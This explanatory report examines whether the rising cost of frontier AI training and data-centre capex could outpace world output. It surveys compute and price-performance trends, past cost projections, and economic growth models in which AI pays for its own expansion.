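# Could the cost of frontier AI progress outgrow the world economy?

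## What AI progress costs and how that is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Developers train a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its internal parameters until it performs well. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers have improved models in large part by increasing training compute. According to *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.

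Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, grows by a few per cent annually. A bill of $1 billion that grows 3.5-fold a year passes $500 billion after five years, while an economy growing at 3 per cent a year expands by about 16 per cent over the same period. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that keeping compute growing at its recent rate takes exponentially increasing amounts of capital. People disagree about how long that capital can keep coming and what happens to AI progress if it stops, partly because they count different things.

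### Spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms

A developer can get more compute by spending more or by getting more for each dollar. Price-performance is the amount of computing that one dollar of hardware buys. A company that spends S dollars in a year at a price-performance of P gets S × P of computing, so from one year to the next:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

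If a company's spending grows 1.7 times a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, the compute it buys grows about 2.2 times a year. After five years, the company buys more than fifty times as much compute a year as at the start, for about fourteen times the money, while the compute each dollar buys has risen less than fourfold. If spending stops growing, yearly purchases of compute grow only as fast as compute per dollar, which is 30 per cent a year in this example.

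The 1.3 matches the older estimate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). A newer calculation from Epoch AI puts the improvement at 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It divides the total rated performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted dollars that buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose at only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the market leader Nvidia, came to account for most of the spending.

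The contributions of spending and price-performance to growth in computing power vary from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on chips, in constant 2025 dollars, add up to about $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025. In 2024 spending tripled and price-performance improved by 23 per cent, so buyers got 3.8 times as much computing power as the year before. In 2025 spending rose only 1.6 times, but the average dollar bought 91 per cent more, and the computing power sold still rose 3.1 times. One good chip generation offset most of a sharp slowdown in spending growth, so a single year's figures should not be given much weight. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, implies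 that spending has grown about 1.7 times a year, though the periods behind the two numbers do not match exactly.

This definition of price-performance uses each chip's specified peak speed, which real workloads do not reach, and counts chips when they are sold, even if they have not been installed. It can also miss gains that matter to users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year when raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

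Progress also comes from better methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques let a model reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given capability takes, so a technique that halves the compute needed doubles the efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency raises its effective compute sixfold, and should get about the same model as it would have by using six times the compute with the old methods.

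In principle, faster growth in spending, price-performance or algorithmic efficiency can make up for slower growth in the others. But the three may not be independent, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute.

The prices customers pay are a poor guide to any one of these factors. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared current and historical prices for running benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They found that the price of achieving a given score had fallen by a factor of around five to ten a year for frontier models. Cheaper chips, better algorithms and thinner profit margins can all contribute to this fall. They also warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. The question about the world economy concerns the best available capability,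 which is getting more expensive even as last year's gets rapidly cheaper.

### One run, one developer, one industry

Reports put "the cost of AI" anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, mostly because they measure different things.

The smallest cost is that of a single training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate it by dividing the training compute by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price of a chip. The largest known run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training uses Nvidia chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 30 per cent utilisation of that speed and $2 an hour, the run takes about 470 million chip-hours and costs a little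 under $1 billion. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At the ends of the ranges that Denain and Wu use for utilisation and price, the same run costs between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion.

The final training run is also only a small part of the cost of producing a model. Developers first run smaller experiments, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Research compute includes all of this, the final runs, and any computing used by automated researchers, but excludes the computing that serves customers. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending in stock-market filings, final runs accounted for about 23 and 12 per cent respectively. The evidence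 covers only three companies, and the error bars are wide. On these figures, treating the cost of the final run as the cost of the model understates it by a factor of four to ten.

A developer's yearly compute bill covers both research and serving customers. Anthropic's is now the best documented, because the company published a prospectus for its share offering. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the filing shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate; in all of 2023 the company spent $433 million. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold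 at OpenAI.

Epoch AI split Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for customers, using press reports that predate the filing. The split matters for who pays, because computing for customers brings in revenue roughly as it is used, while research compute is a bet on the next model. Comparing companies' compute bills requires care, because the same work on the same chips could be included in one company's bill but not another's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales and books all the revenue, whereas until 2026 OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the computing.

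The largest figure is the industry's capital expenditure, or capex, which is yearly spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and their power supply. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capex by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year before, and put their combined guidance for the full year at $720–740 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports analysts' figures of $207 billion for the quarter and close to $750 billion for the year. Both totals are only a rough measure of spending on AI chips. Part of the money goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. A count of four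 companies also leaves out the cloud company Oracle and xAI, now SpaceXAI, which runs the largest known AI data centre.

Capex is the figure to compare with national or world output, because output is measured per year and includes investment. The ratio of AI capex to gross world product is therefore roughly the share of the year's production that goes into building AI capacity. Adding developers' bills would count much of the same hardware twice. Anthropic, for example, rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its payments reimburse them over several years for equipment already counted in their capex. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Such a data centre takes about two years to build, so a cut in capex would affect training runs after a delay.

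Another mistake is to confuse yearly spending with the stock of chips it builds up. Even when spending is flat, the stock can grow rapidly for a while and then more slowly. If a company spends the same sum every year on chips that last five years and never improve, its stock grows from one year's purchases at the end of the first year to five years' purchases at the end of the fifth. Growth stops in the sixth year, when new chips merely replace the oldest. If each dollar also buys 30 per cent more every year, growth slows to 30 per cent a year instead of stopping.

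The real stock has been growing much faster than that. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of 15 million in January 2026. OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 at the end of 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate, to 1.7 million two years later. By then OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute, and all the leading developers together probably used less than half. A developer can therefore grow faster than the industry for some years by taking a larger share of the chips, though this must end because its share can't exceed 100 per cent. Rising shares help explain how training compute could grow fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold.

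### What the money buys

People buy compute to make AI more capable, but capability is harder to measure than compute. One measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, having models attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates success to task length. The time horizon depends on the success rate chosen, since a model that finishes two-hour tasks half the time may manage only much shorter ones 80% of the time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, said that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

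The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on the same scale. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The top score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

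AI progress may be yielding less value for each unit of input, since capability on the ECI rises linearly while the input multiplies rapidly. But this can't be determined from the index alone, because an ECI point is a unit on a statistical scale, and ten points near the top could be worth far more to customers than ten points lower down.

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If 1 per cent more research compute raised algorithmic efficiency by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity would be 0.5, and doubling research compute would raise efficiency by about 41 per cent (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41).

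Research has diminishing returns when each improvement takes more effort than the last. For example, a laboratory might need 100 experiments to double its algorithmic efficiency, 200 to double it again and 400 for the third doubling. If it runs 100 experiments a year, those doublings take one, two and four years, so progress slows even without a budget cut. To keep doubling its efficiency every year, the laboratory would have to double the number of experiments it runs each year.

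Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that AI progress through 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. There are three main views on cost. One is that spending cannot outgrow the economy for much longer, so growth in compute, and AI progress with it, will slow. The second is that AI will raise revenue and output fast enough to pay for its own further growth. The third is that better algorithms, increasingly developed by AI systems, can sustain progress after spending levels off.

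## The view that costs will outrun the economy

The argument that AI spending must soon hit a limit is older than ChatGPT, and several people have estimated when it will. They all measure how fast the compute or cost of the largest training runs is growing, pick a sum that nobody could plausibly spend, and calculate when spending would reach it. The growth must slow before then. How much AI progress would slow with it is a separate question.

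### Projections from 2018 to 2023

The early versions of this view rest on OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in May 2018 and better known as "AI and Compute". It found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the interest in deep learning, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. OpenAI attributed this growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought the trend could continue for several more years because the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware.

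Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford to follow that trend. Carey assumed a 3.5-month doubling and subtracted the falling price of computing, which had dropped tenfold every four to twelve years. That left the cost of the largest experiment growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. It would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), in five to six. Carey chose 1 per cent because the United States had spent about that share on the Manhattan Project. Hardware a thousand times cheaper than the usual trend would buy another three or four years. To keep going for much more than a decade, the economy itself would have to grow tenfold a year. (Carey's footnotes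 mix up years per tenfold rise with tenfold rises per year, which makes these times three to six months too long. The argument doesn't depend on it.)

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, using Google's rental prices and the original 3.4-month doubling. On that trend, the largest run would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than US GDP in June 2026. Cheaper computing would delay the latter date only slightly, to November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Chips would run out even sooner, since by December 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would shift that date by only a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that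 the trend would break within two or three years at the latest. They suspected that it already had, because GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute projected from the trend. They expected growth in compute to slow gradually, with better algorithms and more specialised systems partly compensating for the slowdown.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave a later date, warning in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). A 2022 paper that Heim co-wrote found that training compute was doubling about every six months, or growing fourfold a year. Its lead author, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, said cost was growing about threefold a year, because each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing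 as the year before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A cost that triples every year from $100 million in 2023 passes US GDP in 2034 or 2035, which fits Heim's date.

The starting cost matters much less than the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of the final training run had grown about 3.2-fold a year across 124 systems. Its dollar estimates were often ten times lower than Heim's earlier ones, because they were based on the price of buying hardware instead of renting it. But when costs triple every year, a tenfold error in the starting cost moves the date when they would outrun the economy by only about two years.

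Instead, compute growth slowed long before anyone ran out of money. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the largest run had not doubled in the almost three years since OpenAI's post. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, places the slowdown around 2018 and estimates growth of 4.2 times a year since then, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what the old trend of doubling every 3.4 months would have required by then.

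Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were tiny compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up very quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters. The old trend also looked steeper than it was because of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two outliers that used most of their compute to simulate games.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but it didn't end because spending hit a limit. When compute growth slowed, the most expensive run cost around $10 million, thousands of times less than the sums Carey thought unaffordable. AI also kept advancing, with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all appearing after compute growth had dropped from about tenfold a year to about fourfold. Predictions about demand were less accurate. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* reported that demand for the largest models seemed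 to be slowing, but buyers spent five times as much on AI chips in 2025 as in 2023.

Repeating Carey's exercise today gives nearer limits, because training runs now cost so much more. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, cost about $1 billion, and 1 per cent of US GDP is now about $330 billion. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, one run will cost 1 per cent of GDP around 2030 and all of it around 2034. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* gives a slower rate, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which puts the dates at about 2032 and 2038. Heim's estimate of the mid-2030s therefore still looks like a fair extrapolation, though nobody expects a run to cost all of US GDP.

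A training run that doesn't earn back its cost can become unaffordable well before it costs 1 per cent of GDP. For this reason, Martens (2024) warned of an "economic winter" for AI in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*. Martens thought the cost of training a single model could reach billions of dollars by 2030. Grok 4's training cost came close to that in 2025, and investment has kept rising.

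### Taking chips from everyone else

A newer version of the argument considers the world's total supply of AI chips instead of the price of one training run. Josh You makes it in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million, but data centres need time to install them, so only 12 to 16 million were probably running. The three companies had 20 to 30 per cent of that running total, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15 per cent. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it for cloud customers and content recommendation. All five developers together therefore used less than half of the running chips.

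The leading developers have been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI's data-centre capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI compute grew about threefold in 2025. OpenAI's share of that stock therefore rose, and Josh You expects both OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares to keep rising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

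If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share rises by a third every year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. You calls this a naive illustration, and the timing depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. The computing power that chip makers add each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock slows to that pace while the two companies keep quadrupling theirs, they would have all of it in less than three and a half years. If they slow to threefold growth, that would take almost nine years.

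OpenAI's plans already include some slowing. The company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027, and if that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Taking a larger share of the world's compute is also expensive. Other customers hold much of it under long contracts, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026 when You was writing.

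Developers can also enlarge training runs somewhat by shifting compute they already have. OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so it could enlarge them faster than its total compute grew. But even if it stopped all experiments and put all its research compute into one run, it would gain a factor of about ten, which is less than two years of growth at fourfold a year.

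Once the leading developers use nearly all the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For the world's compute to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Josh You estimates that capex would start from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That is almost 1 per cent of gross world product, and capex already takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Their capex has been growing by about 70 per cent a year, or 84 per cent in the latest quarter. Josh You thinks they could more than double it every year only if AI started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

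You sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, because the stock of chips can keep growing for years while capex stays flat. Suppose that yearly purchases of computing power have been tripling, so that the stock is about 1.5 times the last year's purchases. If capex then stays flat and each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power every year, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second, 1.5-fold in the third and 1.4-fold in the fourth. Developers would notice a sharp slowdown in the first year, but after four years they'd still have more than six times as much computing power as when spending levelled off. They could also keep looking for better methods with the computing power they had.

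### A slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about a year earlier in *Slowdown After 2028*, by looking at the cost of building one training system, meaning all the chips used for a single run and the data centre around them. He starts with the roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022. By 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 newer chips and cost $4–5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, at a cost of $22–28 billion. The computing power of the largest system grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, and its cost grew 2.35-fold a year from 2024 to 2026.

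If the cost kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2030 system probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. When funding stops growing, the largest system improves only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. Between 2022 and 2028 its computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold. The next 2,000-fold increase would take

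ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22 years

and so last until about 2050.

Several commenters on the post questioned the figure of 1.4-fold annual growth. One expected chip production to grow by about 30 per cent a year and performance per unit area of silicon by 20 per cent. Together these give 1.56-fold annual growth, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Another thought that Nvidia might lose most of its profit margin by 2030, making data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov replied that even the largest possible cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three. It would also come early, so growth would look faster before 2030 and slower afterwards by comparison.

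Nesov also expected later increases in compute to improve models less, because developers would run out of text. Many recent models save compute by using only a small part of the model for each word, but they need more text to make good use of a given amount of training compute. A run on the $140 billion system of 2028 would need about 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had about 240 trillion before any filtering. Developers can repeat the same text only about five times with little loss, and up to fifteen times with some benefit, so the shortage would be severe. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with unlimited text, each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last.

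Nesov saw one possible way out in reasoning training, where a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 he found no public evidence that it did much more than draw out abilities the model already had. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising by about 14 points a year since then, so if the gains from reasoning training have a low limit, developers have not visibly reached it. But the index can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of larger models.

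The spending figures now support a later date than 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $140 billion buys a system of just under 4 gigawatts, about a third of the capacity OpenAI may have by the end of 2027. A developer with that much total capacity could build such a system without extraordinary new funding. The $770 billion system, however, would cost slightly more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend on all their capex in 2026.

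### Capex against world output

Simple arithmetic gives a rough date by which the industry's capex would have to stop growing at its recent pace. Suppose that capex is now 1 per cent of gross world product, that it grows g-fold a year, and that output grows by 5 per cent a year in nominal terms, which means including inflation. Capex as a share of output then grows by a factor of g/1.05 each year, and the time it takes to reach a share s is

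t = ln(s / 1%) / ln(g / 1.05)

If capex grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches 2.4 per cent of output after one year, 5.7 per cent after two and 13.5 per cent after three. It passes 10 per cent after about 2.7 years and equals all of output after about 5.3. If capex grows 1.7-fold a year, close to the hyperscalers' recent pace, it reaches those two levels after about 4.8 and 9.6 years.

Nobody could spend the world's entire output on data centres, so the longer times are only outer bounds. Limits on financing and construction would constrain capex much earlier. The starting share makes little difference. If capex begins at half a per cent, both dates move back by about ten months at 2.5-fold growth and about seventeen months at 1.7-fold growth.

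The assumption about chips matters more. The capex growth needed is the growth in compute divided by the growth in price-performance. The table applies this to the fourfold rate at which OpenAI's compute has been growing and the 2.5-fold rate for the industry's yearly additions. For price-performance, it uses the older estimate of a 1.3-fold yearly gain, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49-fold for 2023 to 2025, and the 1.91-fold gain in 2025 alone.

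| Yearly gain in price-performance | Capex growth needed for 4× compute | Years until capex is 10% / 100% of output | Capex growth needed for 2.5× compute | Years until capex is 10% / 100% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 3.1× | 2.1 / 4.3 | 1.9× | 3.8 / 7.6 |
| 1.49× | 2.7× | 2.5 / 4.9 | 1.7× | 4.9 / 9.8 |
| 1.91× | 2.1× | 3.3 / 6.7 | 1.3× | 10.4 / 20.9 |

These times are slightly too long, because the price-performance figures allow for inflation and the growth in capex does not.

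Fourfold growth would push capex past a tenth of world output in little more than three years, even if chips improved every year as much as they did in 2025. At the industry's present pace of 2.5-fold growth, the timing depends much more on chips. Capex would pass that share in under four years if chips improved 1.3-fold a year, but it would take more than ten if they improved 1.91-fold. Someone who expects hardware to keep improving as it did in 2025 could reasonably believe that the industry can maintain its pace into the mid-2030s, though the evidence for that is thin because it comes from a single generation of chips.

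If capex stopped rising as a share of output, it would grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew 3 per cent a year in real terms and price-performance improved 1.3- to 1.49-fold a year, the computing power the industry buys would grow about 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now.

Somewhat faster economic growth would change little. If output grew by 10 per cent a year instead of 5, capex growing 2.5-fold a year would reach a tenth of output less than two months later than it otherwise would. For capex growing at that rate to stay at 1 per cent of output, the world economy would also have to grow 2.5-fold a year. Carey set the same condition in 2018, except that the economy had to grow tenfold.

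## The view that AI will pay for its own growth

The calculations so far treat the world economy as a ceiling that rises by a few per cent a year. People who hold the second view think AI can pay for its own growth in two ways. AI developers can win a growing share of the money people already spend, above all on wages, even if output doesn't grow. AI can also raise output, so that the same share buys more compute each year. Either way, AI brings in money that pays for more compute, which improves AI, which lets it earn more. This is the economic feedback loop. A share of existing spending can't exceed 100 per cent, so lasting growth has to come from rising output.

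### The world's wage bill

Employers around the world pay their workers about $50 trillion a year, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). The four big cloud companies expect their capital spending in 2026 to be about 1.5 per cent of that. Employers could spend money on AI systems that they now spend on wages, if the systems can do the same jobs, so the potential market for such systems is far larger than the market for software. If developers captured a tenth of the wage bill, they would take in $5 trillion a year without any rise in world output.

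AI developers couldn't put all of their revenue into better models. Some would have to pay for the computing that does the work, and competition between developers would push prices down towards that cost, so customers would keep much of the saving. Employers would also switch to AI only if it cost them less than the worker did.

Even so, the wage bill could pay for several more years of growth, though this would only postpone the limit. If the industry's capex starts at Josh You's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027 and grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $5 trillion in less than two years and the whole $50 trillion wage bill in a little over four. At 1.7-fold growth, it would reach $5 trillion in three years and $50 trillion in a little over seven.

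The size of the wage bill also affects how much investors might reasonably spend before the revenue arrives. If the owners of AI could keep a tenth of the wage bill once machines could do all work, reaching that point a year sooner would be worth $5 trillion to them, almost seven times what the four companies expect to spend in 2026. Potlogea and Ho argue on similar grounds that the world may be investing too little in AI. The argument works only if investors believe that machines will be able to do nearly all work, and that the profits will go to them rather than to rivals, customers or tax authorities.

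### Why more output can buy more researchers

For most of history, people formed a loop of this kind. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that this fits the way growth gradually sped up over the centuries. The loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. A rich economy can move more of its workers into research, but it can't use its extra income to manufacture researchers. Research also has diminishing returns.

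AI would restore the loop, because a company can buy more machines with the money that machines earn. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review how this works in standard growth models. Today capital, such as machines and buildings, needs people to work with it. Capital accumulates as output grows, but labour doesn't, so the shortage of labour limits growth. If machines could replace workers entirely, output would be

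Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces. Take machines that produce half their own value every year. If their owners reinvest 60 per cent of that output in more machines, the stock grows by 30 per cent a year before wear and tear, without a single new invention. If inventions also raise A, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

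In these models, automating production is enough for rapid growth, whereas automating research alone may not be. A fixed resource such as land would slow the process, though perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can do all the work and land earns 5 per cent of all income, technology that improves by 1 per cent a year produces growth of 20 per cent a year. When capital earns a third of income, as it does now, the same improvement produces growth of only 1.5 per cent.

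Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap a machine worker would have to be to produce explosive growth, which they define as gross world product growing by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the usual rate. If an AI could do an average American's work with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common guess at the human brain's computing power, the chips for one such worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then build machine workers fast enough for explosive growth, even with no technical progress and no fall in chip prices. The weakest assumption is that AI software would use computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

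Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and customers who prefer human-made goods and services, and find none decisive. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if governments coordinated worldwide for a long time, despite strong incentives to develop AI. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, but warn against putting much confidence in that estimate.

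### The explosion condition

These arguments mostly concern machines that can do nearly everything. A more recent model shows that much less automation might be enough. The economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek present it in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They model an economy in which progress in one field of research speeds up research in others. Better chips can run more automated researchers, and better algorithms get more research out of each chip. This technological feedback loop works alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

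A number β measures how quickly returns to research diminish in each field. It is the percentage by which research effort must rise, after the technology has improved by 1 per cent, to keep it improving at the same rate. Davidson and colleagues use values of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, which covers the rest of the economy. A lasting 1 per cent increase in research effort therefore improves a technology by 1/β per cent in the long run, which is about 1 per cent for software, 5 per cent for hardware and 0.3 per cent for general technology.

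Now let machines do a share f of the research in some field, and let the total amount of work that machines can do rise by 1 per cent. That increase might come from more chips, better chips or better software. Research effort in the field rises by about f per cent, and its technology eventually improves by f/β per cent. If the field is software or hardware, the improvement adds to the work that machines can do, and the process repeats. Growth explodes if each 1 per cent increase leads to a further increase of more than 1 per cent. In a simplified version of the model, this happens when

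f(software)/1 + f(hardware)/0.2 + e > 1

The term e, for the economic feedback loop, is the percentage by which 1 per cent more machine work raises output, and with it the money available for chips. Part of e comes from machines in ordinary production and about equals the share of that work they do. The rest comes from machines in general research and equals the share of research they do, divided by 3.1 and multiplied by 1.5. The factor of 1.5 accounts for the extra ordinary equipment that a more productive economy builds, and is based on the assumption that capital earns a third of all income.

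Davidson and colleagues report that growth becomes explosive if machines do 13 per cent of the work everywhere, 17 per cent of software and hardware research, or 20 per cent of hardware research alone. The simplified condition gives almost the same thresholds:

| Work done by machines | Software term | Hardware term | Economic term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% of everything | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
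| 17% of software and hardware research | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.32 |

Hardware contributes most in the first three cases, because dividing by its β of 0.2 multiplies the effect of automation by five. The economic feedback loop supplies only a fifth of the total in the first case and nothing in the next two. If hardware research had the same diminishing returns as software, with β equal to 1, machines would have to do about 29 per cent of the work everywhere, instead of 13 per cent. A β of 0.2 fits the decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors, but it may be too optimistic as chips approach physical limits.

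In the paper's simulation, shown in the last row, Davidson and colleagues assumed that machines do all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and they matched the model to recent trends in AI progress. Growth reached a singularity within six years, meaning that output heads for infinity at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so the result is better read as a sign of very fast acceleration than as a forecast of output in year six. Full automation of software research is also a large assumption. It brings the sum to 1 without any contribution from hardware or the economy, so the simulation depends heavily on the software feedback loop.

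### Spending before the returns arrive

A condition on growth rates does not determine how much an economy would choose to invest. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, addresses that choice. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) explains that investment buys compute and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), includes extra costs for expanding too quickly and limits on hardware efficiency. In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest each year to maximise people's consumption over time.

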